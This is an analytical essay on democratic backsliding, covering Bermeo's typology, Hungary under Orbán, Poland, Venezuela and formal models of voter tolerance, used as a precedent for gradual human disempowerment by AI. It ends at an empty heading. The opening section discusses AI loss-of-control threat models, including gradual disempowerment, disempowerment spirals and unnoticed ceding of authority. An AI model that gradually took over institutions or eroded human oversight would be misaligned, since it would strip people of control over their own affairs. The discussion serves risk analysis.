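# Democratic backsliding as a precedent for gradual erosion that goes uncorrected

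## What is democratic backsliding, and why compare it with losing control to AI?

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's institutions by its own elected government, usually in steps. For example, a president wins an election, then rewrites the rules for appointing judges, then those for broadcasters, then the electoral law. Some years later the country still holds elections, but the president is very unlikely to lose them. Political scientists began to use the term widely only after 1990, when coups became rarer and this slower kind of decline became more common.

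Some people who study artificial intelligence fear that humans could gradually lose control of their institutions to AI, and they cite democratic backsliding as a case in which societies let their safeguards erode little by little. Others think people would have time to notice and reverse a slow loss. Both views depend on how societies respond to gradual erosion, and the history of backsliding offers some evidence about that.

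### From coups to lawful erosion

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo defined backsliding broadly as any case in which people acting for the state, whether generals or presidents, weaken or abolish an institution that a democracy depends on. She identified six forms of backsliding and found that three had declined since the Cold War.

Open-ended military coups became rarer. The chance that a democracy would face a coup attempt of any kind fell to a thirty-year low after 1995. It rose slightly towards 2010 but stayed well below its 1960s level, in data that end in 2014. Executive coups, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992, also became rare. Bermeo counted five in the democracies of the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Blatant fraud on election day declined too, judging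 by Western monitors' allegations up to 2012, and a diplomat Bermeo quotes said that only amateurs still stole elections on the day of the vote.

The other three forms persisted or grew. In a promissory coup, soldiers oust an elected government and promise to hold elections soon. Such coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. In strategic election manipulation, the incumbent (the leader or party in office) gains an unfair advantage long before polling day by keeping rivals off the ballot, packing the electoral commission or restricting opponents' airtime. This seldom breaks the law in any obvious way. Executive aggrandizement matters most for the comparison with AI. An elected leader removes the checks on executive power one after another, using votes, referendums and decrees that the law allows.

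Bermeo argues that the shift happened because politicians responded to incentives. The older forms declined partly because foreign donors had begun to cut aid after illegal overthrows and election monitors had become good at spotting stuffed ballot boxes. Ambitious leaders moved to methods that triggered neither reaction and were harder to punish.

Aggrandizement removes two kinds of checks. Vertical checks come from citizens, chiefly through elections and protest, as when voters throw out a governing party that has abused its office. Horizontal checks come from other institutions, such as courts, legislatures, parties and the press, as when a constitutional court strikes down a law that the government's majority has just passed. According to *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018), both kinds are meant to make officials explain what they do and to let the public or another arm of the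 state punish them for breaking the rules.

Ecuador under Rafael Correa, one of Bermeo's cases, shows how the process can look from inside. In 2007 Correa asked voters whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 percent agreed. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved the new constitution. New rules on licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats followed, while poverty and inequality fell sharply. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, and its nearest rival held less than 9 percent. In December 2015 that legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

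Correa had won every election he fought, and the main steps had a popular vote or a legislative majority behind them. Unlike with a coup, it is hard to say what day Ecuadorian democracy ended, or even to be confident that it did. Bermeo adds that this doubt is often reasonable, because established democracies regularly revise their electoral and media laws, the institutions under attack are sometimes corrupt, and some supporters of the changes sincerely want a more inclusive democracy.

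Scholars have much the same trouble, even with hindsight and coded data. Waldner and Lust warn that not every quarrel over district boundaries or executive privilege amounts to backsliding. They count a case only when a government has degraded at least two of competition, participation and accountability. They also report a comparison of five datasets that can record change within a regime. One showed movement towards autocracy in under 3 percent of its cases and another in over 11 percent. The datasets' ratings of how democratic a country was correlated at about 0.85, but their ratings of whether it was getting worse correlated at only 0.33 on average. That weak correlation gives some reason to doubt that people will notice a gradual decline as it happens.

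### The dispute about AI

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people as workers, voters and customers. That dependence shrinks as machines outcompete people and take over their work. This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing anything, because those who refuse to hand over a task fall behind those who agree.

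Losing control to AI resembles democratic backsliding in how it could happen and in what people stand to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control without any coup, through small decisions that each look sensible because they save time or money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses democratic checks and balances, which let the people keep a government's goals in line with their own, as an example of control. If software came to do most of a ministry's work, the public would still need some way to do this.

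Some people find a slow transition to advanced AI reassuring because it leaves time to respond. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems generally smarter than humans, so that people and governments could see what was happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) repeats that society finds ways to evolve along with the technology, but adds that superintelligence might arrive too fast for ordinary regulation to do much. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an economic reason to expect a slow transition, which is that every stage between inventing a method and using it across the economy has its own speed limit.

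These arguments concern how much time people will have. On what people would do with that time, the philosopher Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a more useful argument. It argues that gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that holds them back. In these scenarios society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas disruptive technology has repeatedly met organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike with AI among their grievances. The older examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. The machine-breakers noticed early and fought hard, but the machines stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

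Ben Eisenpress explicitly compared losing control to AI with democratic backsliding in *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He noted that Hitler and Putin first gained power through democratic processes and then removed checks and balances incrementally, and he saw nothing to stop AI from taking a similar path. The argument is only a few sentences long, and Hitler is a poor example of incremental change compared with Putin, because he gained the power to make laws without parliament less than two months after he was appointed chancellor.

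Other sources suggest why a slow loss of control might go uncorrected. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might go undetected until humans have ceded their authority. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the first firms and politicians to hand decisions to AI would succeed, which would encourage their rivals to copy them. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is. Kulveit and colleagues say humans might fail to notice the process or fail to coordinate to stop it. A company that gains by replacing workers can spend those gains on influencing the state and public opinion, which is where resistance would have to come from.

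*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes threats that damage the ability to respond to them. For example, organised crime takes over a city by frightening witnesses and corrupting the police, so each gain makes the next one easier. Beyond some threshold, which usually comes well before the final collapse, the city can no longer recover without outside help. One commenter replied that governments ignore a danger only until it does real damage. The United States neglected airport security before the attacks of September 11, 2001 and overreacted afterwards. On this view, people should fear sudden threats. Another commenter compared the problem to a bank failure, because an organisation may discover that it has lost the power to act only when it tries to act. People therefore have to notice the problem while they can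 still do something about it.

Bermeo's article gives reasons to expect that gradual erosion will go uncorrected and reasons to expect that it can be reversed. Changes to district boundaries or electoral commissions may seem too technical to provoke mass protests, and a government can portray the judges and journalists who object as special interests. Bermeo expected "only fragmented resistance" to piecemeal erosion because no single event would trigger a larger response. Yet Bermeo also preferred erosion to the sudden breakdowns of the past, because a partly damaged democracy still has working institutions that can repair the others, and because opponents can regain power as long as some electoral competition survives. Recent events supported this view when Bermeo wrote, at the end of 2015. Venezuela's opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, and Ecuador's president, Rafael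 Correa, had announced that he would not run again. The Venezuelan example is weaker now, because a Supreme Court loyal to the government later voided that legislature's acts.

### What the precedent would have to show

Countries where backsliding was slow and resistance was weak are easy to find, but the pessimists also need evidence that gradualness itself weakened the resistance. Resistance may have been weak for other reasons. Bermeo observes that aggrandizement tends to happen where a majority already supports the leader and the opposition has discredited itself. People in such a country might have accepted the same changes all at once. Comparing aggrandizement with coups does not isolate the effect of gradualness, because a coup is illegal as well as sudden, and donors who cut off aid after one may be reacting to the illegality. Better evidence would come from similar people who face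 the same loss, some all at once and some in pieces. If those who faced it in pieces resisted just as strongly, or used the extra time to organise, that would support the optimists on this point.

The pessimists also need to show that correction failed or came too late. That requires counting successes as well as failures, and deciding whether success means removing the leader or restoring the checks, since one can happen without the other. In April 2026, Hungary's voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power, in what the Ash Center's *Terms of Engagement*, a Harvard podcast, presents as a resounding defeat. The same election could be cited as proof that correction works or as proof that it is slow. The count is also biased against the quickest corrections, because under a rule like Waldner and Lust's, an attempt that a court blocks at the first step may never do enough damage to qualify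 as backsliding. The optimists need to show that correction is common and that it usually arrives while there is still something to save.

Finally, the comparison holds only if the causes of backsliding also operate where AI runs the institution. The most obvious difference is that backsliding is deliberate. Waldner and Lust speak of "clearly intended efforts" to change how a democracy works, while gradual disempowerment needs nobody to intend it. That could make correction harder, since there would be no incumbent for voters to remove, or easier, since no leader would be packing the courts to prevent repair. Optimists face a similar problem, because voters, courts and journalists have sometimes stopped an elected leader, but only when they could see and contest what the leader was doing. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that administration through AI can make failures less visible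 to the public and harder to contest, even when the underlying risk has not fallen. If the causes are too different, neither side can use what happened in Ecuador or Hungary as evidence about AI.

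## How are checks dismantled one lawful step at a time?

Hungary is the usual example, partly because its democracy had been so well established. Its voters turned out three governments between 1990 and 2006, and the country joined the European Union in 2004. Cohen's *Radicalised Conservatism in the Hungarian Constitution* (2024) describes Hungary as perhaps the only consolidated democracy to have turned fully into a hybrid regime, one that mixes democratic and autocratic practices. Most of the steps in that change were votes in parliament, so their order and the official reasons for them are easy to trace.

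### Hungary from 2010 to 2022

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote. Electoral rules written by earlier parliaments gave them 68 percent of the seats. Voters were punishing the Socialists for a deep recession and for a leaked recording in which a Socialist prime minister admitted lying about the economy. Scheppele (2018) explains in *Autocratic Legalism* that a single two-thirds vote in Hungary's one-chamber parliament was enough to amend the constitution. Orbán could therefore change the rules that stood in his way and seldom had to break them.

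Viktor Orbán began with Hungary's Constitutional Court. Until July 2010 a committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated its judges, so a government needed some opposition support to put a name forward. Fidesz replaced this with a committee based on the parties' shares of seats, which gave Fidesz control of nominations. Judges still needed two-thirds of parliament to vote for them, the same threshold Germany's parliament uses for its constitutional judges. The threshold makes the main German parties bargain because a government there rarely holds two-thirds of the seats, but Hungary's government held that many after the 2010 election and could elect judges without the opposition.

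The Court's existing judges could still rule against the government. In October 2010 they struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments in the public sector. Within a month parliament had amended the constitution to stop the Court reviewing most tax and budget laws. The public finances were weak, and few people felt sorry for officials leaving with large payoffs. But the new constitution kept the restriction, and the Council of Europe's constitutional advisers objected, as Diritti Comparati's *The new Hungarian Constitution and Europe* reports.

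Parliament rebuilt media regulation in the same months. The prime minister appointed the head of a new media authority for nine years. Parliament elected the other four members of its Media Council, all nominees of the governing parties, for the same term. The council could fine newspapers and websites as well as broadcasters, allotted radio frequencies, and had a say over media mergers. The government said it was replacing an outdated 1996 law and applying a European directive, and it answered critics by listing similar provisions in other European countries.

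There was a respectable case for the next step, a new constitution. The existing one dated formally from 1949, and its 1989 preamble described it as temporary. The Venice Commission, the same Council of Europe advisers, welcomed new constitutions in former communist countries in general in its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011), and noted that this one drew on those of Poland, Finland, Switzerland and Austria. A clause from the 1990s had required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a replacement. Fidesz repealed that clause with a two-thirds vote, which was legal because the four-fifths requirement did not apply to repealing the clause itself. The governing parties introduced their draft on 14 March 2011 and passed it on 18 April with only their own votes.

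Hungary's new constitution referred more than 50 times to "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Hungary already had such laws, as did Austria and Croatia. They usually cover matters like parliamentary procedure, where broad agreement is desirable, but the new ones also covered family policy, taxation and pensions. The Venice Commission warned that the more policy a parliament puts beyond the reach of a simple majority, the less future elections can change. Halmai (2012), in *Towards an illiberal democracy*, likewise objected that the government could now entrench its economic and social policy. The later laws on courts, media and elections were also cardinal laws, so a successor government would find them hard to repeal.

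The Constitutional Court grew from eleven judges to fifteen in September 2011. By then, parliament had filled seven of the fifteen seats under the new nomination rule. The official reason was workload, because the Court was about to start hearing individuals' complaints that the state had violated their rights. Turkey had made the same pair of changes a year earlier. According to Scheppele, the combination left critics in both countries unsure whether the government was packing the court or giving it the resources it needed. At the same time, Hungary abolished a right that few other European countries offer, which had let anyone challenge a law before the Court whether or not it affected them.

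In January 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. The government said this brought judges into line with the general pension age. Senior judges held most of the leadership posts, so the change opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies, by Scheppele's account. The head of a new National Judicial Office, whom parliament had elected for nine years, largely decided who filled them. The Constitutional Court struck down the lower retirement age in July 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it that November. By then other judges had taken over most of the leadership posts, and they generally kept them.

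Hungary's parliament passed a new election law in December 2011. It cut the number of seats from 386 to 199, which was popular. It also redrew the districts, which was overdue because the Constitutional Court had ruled in 2005 that their populations were too unequal. The law also abolished the second round of voting, which had let opposition parties unite behind the stronger candidate. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 percent of the party-list vote and 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

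By 2013, Fidesz had chosen a majority of the judges on the Constitutional Court. That March, parliament amended the constitution again, adding several measures that the Court had struck down and barring the Court from judging the content of constitutional amendments. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015, and the following year it narrowly failed to pass a constitutional amendment on migration. It regained its two-thirds majority in 2018.

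Owners friendly to the government acquired private media more slowly, and mostly through sales. In 2011 the Media Council blocked a merger between two foreign publishers. They sold some of their newspapers to a third company in 2014 so that the merger could go ahead. That company closed Népszabadság, the largest opposition daily, in October 2016, and weeks later a firm linked to a friend of Orbán bought the company. In November 2018 owners close to the government gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. The government exempted this merger from review by declaring it of strategic national importance, using a clause that parliament had added to competition law in 2013. The Constitutional Court upheld the exemption in 2020.

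In 2020, Hungary's parliament gave the government wide powers to rule by decree during the pandemic. That December, it required parties to run candidates in 71 districts, up from 27, before they could present a national list. This made it harder for small opposition parties to divide the districts among themselves while keeping separate lists. Six of them ran together in 2022 and lost heavily to Fidesz, which won 54 percent of the list vote and 135 seats.

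### What the rules did together

If the opposition had won an ordinary majority in 2014, it could not have amended the cardinal laws. The chief prosecutor, the head of the judicial office and the Media Council would have stayed for years, and the constitutional judges for longer still. A Budget Council of earlier appointees could have blocked the budget, and if none had passed by 31 March, the president, whom the old parliament had elected, could have dissolved parliament. Many democracies have fiscal councils, and most allow someone to dissolve parliament. Long terms normally protect officials from the government of the day, but when one party fills all the posts at once, they also keep its appointees in place after it loses power.

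Scheppele's best example of harmful combination is Hungary's 2011 election law. American states draw districts to favour one party, and Germany lets a district's population differ from the average by up to 15 percent. In a hypothetical country with a million voters in ten districts, the governing party could use both rules to draw six districts of 90,000 voters, where it wins 51 percent, and four of 115,000, where it wins 35 percent. It would take six of the ten seats with about 44 percent of the vote, and every district would be within the German limit. Most of the gain comes from where the boundaries run, and the unequal sizes lower the vote share the party needs by only about one percentage point. Germany can tolerate unequal districts because its party-list seats bring each party's share of seats into line with its share of the national vote. Hungary's list seats did much less to correct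 the result, and the law even gave the winners extra list votes for their winning margins in the districts.

An official could therefore defend each rule by pointing to a respectable country that had it. The comparison was often accurate, but it left out whatever kept the rule harmless in that country. Scheppele adds that the fifty American states each draw their own districts, with near-equal populations and some review by judges, whereas Hungary's government redrew the whole country's districts at once.

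These changes did not create an old-style dictatorship. Halmai (2018), in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, stresses that they restored neither a one-party state nor a police state. The opposition won Budapest in 2019. Scheppele warned that such leaders become impossible to remove once they have finished dismantling checks, but this was too strong, since Hungarians removed Orbán in 2026. Even so, Cohen reports that Hungary's score from Freedom House, a monitoring group, fell from 93 out of 100 in 2009 to 66 in 2023. V-Dem, a project in Gothenburg that scores countries from experts' assessments, dates the breakdown of Hungarian democracy to 2018, according to Williamson, Akor and Edgell in *Democracy in Trouble*. Most of the laws that did the damage were at least five years old by then.

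### Three legal accounts of the pattern

Scheppele calls the method autocratic legalism, which means using an electoral mandate and lawful procedure to remove the limits on a leader's power. According to de Sa e Silva, the political scientist Javier Corrales had used the term for Venezuela before Scheppele developed and popularised it. Scheppele thinks observers should become suspicious when an elected leader launches a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check him, even if each measure is lawful. This test can give warning before much damage is done, and in Hungary it would have done so by the end of 2010. But it requires judging the leader's intentions, which are easiest to dispute at the start.

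*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) focuses more on ordinary laws than on constitutions. Stealth authoritarianism is the use of legal tools that respected democracies also have, such as libel suits, tax prosecutions and voter registration rules, to make it harder for another party to win power. Russia, for example, can defend its criminal libel law by pointing to similar laws in Canada, Italy and the United States. Varol uses the term for practices rather than a type of regime, so an established democracy can engage in it too. Abuse of such a law looks much like legitimate use to an outside observer.

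On Varol's account, much of what Fidesz did was not very stealthy, because he counts packing courts and replacing constitutions among the older methods, which people at home and abroad detect fairly easily. The Hungarian record supports him. The Venice Commission criticised the new constitution two months after parliament passed it, and in July 2011 the European Parliament voted by 331 to 274 to ask Hungary to address the criticisms. Despite this early public criticism, the erosion continued for years.

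The public may have had a harder time noticing the erosion. Scheppele, like Bermeo, notes that such changes are technical, and adds that people still see the same institutions standing. The government also had some influence over what people heard. In HCLU's *NGOs analyze Government reactions concerning the Venice Commission's opinion*, three Hungarian rights groups complained that the opinion had no official translation and that governing-party politicians had made misleading statements about it.

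Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, judge a political system more by its condition than by its leader's method. They distinguish authoritarian reversion, a rapid and complete collapse, from constitutional retrogression, a gradual but substantial decay of competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law. All three must decay at roughly the same time. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal does not meet their definition because elections stayed competitive and speech stayed free, even though Roosevelt tried to pack the Supreme Court and broke the custom of serving only two terms.

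Requiring clear damage to the media, courts and elections protects reformers from false accusations but delays the warning. Hungary had changed its media rules by the end of 2010 and its courts during 2011, but it did not hold a parliamentary election under its new election law until 2014. Anyone who waited for clear damage to all three would have waited four years, and by then the Constitutional Court had a Fidesz-appointed majority.

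Backsliding is also hard to measure. Huq and Ginsburg used falls in scores on Polity, a long-running index of democracy, as a crude proxy for retrogression and found 37 cases in 25 countries. Their list includes Belgium in 2007 but omits Hungary and Poland, two of their article's main examples.

### Turkey, Venezuela and Poland

Leaders elsewhere have attacked many of the same institutions. *Trash-Talking Democracy* (Stokes, 2024) lists their targets as the press, courts, elections, legislatures and opposition parties, the civil service, other public bodies and civil society groups, and finds that attacks on the press and the high courts tend to come early. Williamson and colleagues compared nine cases, some of which recovered, and found that incumbents restricted the media and civil society in all of them. Some of this resemblance comes from copying. Poland's government took control of lower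 courts through the courts' presidents, as Hungary's had done, and Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood government proposed lowering the judges' retirement age.

The order of the steps depends largely on what the leader lacks at the start. When Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, his party and its allies held only about a third of the seats in the legislature, so he started with the constitution. He called a vote on electing an assembly to write a new one and designed the rules for that election. His side won 95 percent of the seats with 60 percent of the vote. The new constitution abolished the senate, and new elections then gave Chávez the legislative majority that Orbán had from the start.

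Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had a majority in Turkey from the start but moved more slowly on the constitution. He changed it through a series of referendums while putting many of his own choices on the Constitutional Court. In April 2017, more than fourteen years after his party first won power, 51 percent of voters approved abolishing the office of prime minister and giving executive power to the president. Scheppele notes that for years it was unclear whether Erdoğan planned any structural changes.

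Poland's Law and Justice party won the presidency and parliament in 2015 but lacked the supermajority needed to amend the constitution, so it tried to disable the Constitutional Tribunal by ordinary law. The president refused to swear in judges whom the previous parliament had chosen, and the new parliament elected others. A law in December 2015 then required 13 of the 15 judges to be present for a ruling, when fewer than 13 had an undisputed right to sit. It also made the Tribunal hear cases in the order they arrived, so it could not hear urgent ones first. If the judges had followed the law, they could not have ruled on whether it was valid. They struck it down in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the judgment.

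Huq and Ginsburg treat this as an example of what a determined party can do within normal constitutional rules. That seems generous, since a government that ignores a constitutional court's ruling has stopped following the rules. Orbán could usually amend the constitution when judges blocked him, but the Polish government had to defy them openly, which gave its opponents something obvious to object to. In 2017, protests led the president, who came from the same party, to veto two of three further bills on the judiciary.

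### Routes other than legislative capture

*Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues) compares fifteen countries and groups them by how their leaders eroded democracy. Hungary, Poland, Turkey, India, Serbia and Moldova are cases of legislative capture, in which a disciplined party passes whatever the executive needs. Opponents are slow to unite against legislative capture because the parliament doing the damage is elected and they still have seats in it. For the same reason, they keep a chance of winning it back at an election.

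Leaders with popular support but no majority in the legislature can bypass it with referendums, as Chávez did in Venezuela and Rafael Correa did in Ecuador. The comparison calls this plebiscitary override, and it places more weight on the courts' role at the very beginning than most accounts do. Neither country's constitution provided for a constituent assembly, so both presidents needed their supreme court's approval, and both got it.

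An executive who has neither a legislative majority nor enough support to win a referendum may simply seize power. In 2021, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed the prime minister and closed parliament. Executives can also seize power gradually by issuing decrees, appointing loyalists and harassing critics. The comparison includes Malawi and Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro in this group.

In Guatemala, Benin, Indonesia and Nicaragua, democracy eroded through collusion among elites. Rival politicians shared power and took turns in office while citizens lost influence over all of them. This can happen without any single leader growing stronger, so an observer who watches only for executive aggrandizement could miss it. In Nicaragua, though, such a deal helped Daniel Ortega return to the presidency in 2007, and he then built an autocracy.

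The fifteen countries cannot show how common each route is, because Riedl and colleagues chose them to illustrate the differences and to include equal numbers of three kinds of outcome. Leaders also switch routes. Chávez turned to legislative capture once he had a majority, and Orbán obtained decree powers even though his party already controlled parliament.

### The incumbents' defence

Orbán's supporters said he had a mandate. In 2010 he plainly did, and in 2022 he again won more than half of the vote, even if the campaign was unfair. His voters were tired of a discredited government, and Hungary's old constitution was explicitly provisional. Cohen finds that the new constitution was justified with familiar conservative values, such as the traditional family, duty to the community and national history, which many voters sincerely hold. An elected government may legislate for those values.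 A weak separation of powers does not prove bad faith either, since Britain's is weaker than most.

However, the mandate covered less than Fidesz claimed. The party had not campaigned on a new constitution in 2010, and it never held a referendum on the text, unlike Correa in Ecuador. In 2014 most voters chose other parties, but Fidesz still won two-thirds of the seats. Bakó (2023) argues that Hungary's system was neither a tyranny nor the rule of a majority. The cardinal laws are the hardest part to reconcile with the popular will, because they prevented a later majority from changing taxes and pensions as freely as the 2010 majority had.

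The other defence was that an old elite had never been held accountable. Poland's government said it was clearing out "postcommunists", and Hungary's Socialists did descend from the former ruling party. Some complaints about opponents were fair. In 2015 Poland's outgoing parliament tried to fill five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, and the Tribunal later ruled two of those appointments invalid. In Hungary, judges over 62 had begun their careers under communism, so removing them did remove part of that elite.

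But a judge's age doesn't show how they behaved before 1989. Fidesz could have examined individual records to deal with the communist past, and it could have protected the courts' independence by letting judges or the opposition help choose the replacements. Instead, it gave most of that power to one official, who was married to one of the constitution's main drafters and whom Fidesz's own majority had elected to a nine-year term.

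## Why is each step accepted when the total harm is large?

Hungary's government made most of its changes in public, and critics objected to many of them within weeks. An account of gradual erosion therefore has to explain why people who saw a step coming and disliked it still let it pass. An example with invented numbers shows how letting a step pass can look reasonable every time and still end badly.

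Suppose a government plans six steps, each of which does 4 units of harm to everyone else. Those who resist lose 10 units in money, careers and time, but if they succeed, they prevent all the remaining steps. Resistance is certain to work before the first step, and each completed step lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points because the government gains control of another court or broadcaster.

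| Before step | Harm still to come | Chance that resistance works | Harm that resistance can expect to prevent | Cost of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 100% | 24 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 60% | 9.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

A person who weighs each step by itself never resists, because each step does 4 units of harm and resisting does 10. If the government took all six steps at once, the same person would resist immediately. Someone who looks at the whole series should resist before step one and can still justify resisting before step two. Before step three, it is already too late to justify it, even though two-thirds of the harm is still to come.

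The falling chance of success matters a good deal here, because resistance would still be worthwhile before step four if it stayed certain to work. It also matters that one successful act of resistance ends the series. If the government could try again the following year, resisting would never be worthwhile.

But gradualness cannot be the whole explanation, even in this example. Someone who knows the plan would resist at the start, however small the steps are. Something else must explain why people do not treat the first step as the start of a series, or why they tolerate the series anyway.

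### The common framework

Theorists have proposed several such reasons, usually as a mathematical game between a leader and the people who might stop him. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) fits ten of these games into one framework with three players. The incumbent attempts a step of some size, such as a law on judicial appointments. A restrainer, who could be a court, an opposition party or anyone else able to object, decides whether to oppose it. Opposing it leaves the restrainer worse off by an amount *c* and blocks the step with probability *q*. If the restrainer does nothing, the step goes through.

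The incumbent then proposes a policy, and voters decide whether to keep supporting him. If they desert him, he may still stay in office, and the bigger the step he completed, the better his chances. A completed step can also let him impose a wider range of policies.

The restrainer should oppose a step when *q* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *H* is the harm she would suffer if the step were completed. In the example above, *c* was 10 and *q* fell from 100 percent to zero. The framework covers a single round, and the models differ mainly in how they repeat that round and in what the players don't know. All of them assume that somebody is choosing to weaken democracy. Grillo and colleagues therefore avoid the word "erosion", which suggests a process that nobody is driving.

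### Voters who would rather keep the incumbent

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how small steps can add up to a catastrophe without the people they hurt reacting in time. The voters in their model place no value on democracy for its own sake. They care about policy, and they want to be able to replace a government because a better one may come along. (Svolik's polarization model differs in giving voters a real attachment to democracy, which their policy preferences can outweigh.)

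In each period the incumbent can tilt the rules a little further in his favour. Each tilt raises the chance that he will stay in office against the voters' wishes. That chance starts at zero and does not fall while he remains in power. Challengers vary in quality from one period to the next. Some want exactly what the voters want, and the rest are more extreme than the incumbent, in the opposite direction.

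As a rough calculation, suppose the voters' ideal policy is at 0, a perfect challenger shares it, and an extreme challenger's ideal is at −1. Each politician carries out his own ideal policy, and the voters' loss per term is the square of its distance from theirs. Under an incumbent at 0.3, they lose 0.09 per term, compared with 1 under the extreme challenger. Even a perfect challenger would later save them only 0.09 per term, so they have little reason to protect their power to replace the incumbent. Under an incumbent at 0.9, they lose 0.81. Keeping him instead of the extremist saves them only 0.19, while a perfect challenger would save them 0.81, so they have good reason to punish him for tilting elections unless perfect challengers almost never appear.

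This produces two routes to backsliding. A popular incumbent tilts the rules in his favor at every opportunity, and voters keep supporting him. An unpopular incumbent is so unlikely to win honestly that tilting the rules is his only hope. Voters expect him to do it and turn against him even when the challenger is worse, so he has no reason for restraint. In an earlier draft, Luo and Przeworski called the first route "populism" and the second "polarization". Ecuador under Correa, where large majorities approved the main changes, looks like populism, while Venezuela after the opposition won the legislature in 2015 looks more like polarization.

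Democracy is safe somewhere between the two, but published descriptions of the safe range differ. Luo and Przeworski write that opposing politicians must be neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. Grillo and colleagues write that the incumbent must be sufficiently unpopular and the challenger unlikely to be better. This second description makes sense as a middle range, in which the incumbent is weak enough that voters would punish him for tilting the playing field and his rivals are weak enough that he can hope to win without doing so. It doesn't mean that unpopular incumbents are harmless, because under polarization they are dangerous. Luo and Przeworski add that voters have to let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office, so a public that tolerated no advantage at all would also put democracy at risk.

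On the populist route, voters know what is happening and consent to it, so better information would not change their minds, though a better opposition might. This result holds only if voters care about democracy solely for the policies it brings them.

A leader's own party can face much the same choice. In a model by Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik, which Grillo and colleagues also review, party colleagues who punish a leader for manipulating elections improve the opposition's chances, and they lose the most by doing so when the leader is charismatic. Popularity therefore makes backsliding more likely in this model, and very low popularity does not also raise the risk.

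### Voters who cannot tell a reform from a power grab

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models how voters who firmly oppose authoritarian rule can still end up with it. The incumbent may be an ideologue, who wants more power only to carry out his policies, or a closet autocrat, who also wants power for its own sake. Both propose institutional reforms. Voters see the proposal without knowing which kind of leader made it, then either keep him or replace him with a challenger who would preserve the status quo.

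We can calculate the largest reform voters will tolerate from the payoffs that Grillo and colleagues give for this model. Let *ρ* be the size of the reform, from 0 to 1, and suppose that either kind of leader will push policy as far as the reform allows. Let *β* be the policy the voters want and *α* the probability that the leader is a closet autocrat. If the voters keep him, they lose (*ρ* − *β*)² because policy misses their ideal, plus an expected *αρ*² from the abuse of power. If they replace him, they lose *β*², because policy stays at zero. They therefore keep him as long as *ρ* ≤ 2*β*/(1 + *α*).

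Suppose voters want a policy of 0.4. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that the leader is a closet autocrat, they accept any reform up to about 0.73. If they think the chance is 50 percent, they still accept reforms up to 0.53. A closet autocrat can therefore propose the same reform as an ideologue, up to that limit, and voters learn nothing about him from the proposal. Some of them will regret accepting it when they find out he was an autocrat.

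The same uncertainty makes resistance less likely in the opening example. Suppose people are unsure whether step one begins the series of six or is a harmless reform. Resisting has a downside of 10 and a benefit of 24 if the series is real, so it is worthwhile only if they are at least 42 percent sure that it is. Before step two they have more evidence, but resistance is less likely to work and there is less left to save, so they need to be at least 63 percent sure. Before step three, resisting is not worthwhile even if they are certain. Whether anyone resists in time depends on whether the evidence accumulates faster than the chance of success declines.

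In some of the model's outcomes, voters hold leaders to a stricter limit, which an ideologue will respect but a closet autocrat will not. The stricter limit also leaves voters with a weaker policy than they wanted. Chiopris and colleagues report clear support for the model's implications from their survey experiment in Poland.

People who think an autocrat is unlikely to appear in their country will tolerate larger reforms, so, other things being equal, a country with a long democratic record is more exposed to gradual erosion. Hungary had a fairly good record in 2010, and its government could give a believable reason for adding judges to the constitutional court.

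The model assumes that voters can still remove the leader after they have seen the reform. If the reform itself protects him from defeat, mistaking him for an ideologue does more harm, so cautious voters should set a stricter limit on reform from the start.

### Courts that want to keep emergency powers available

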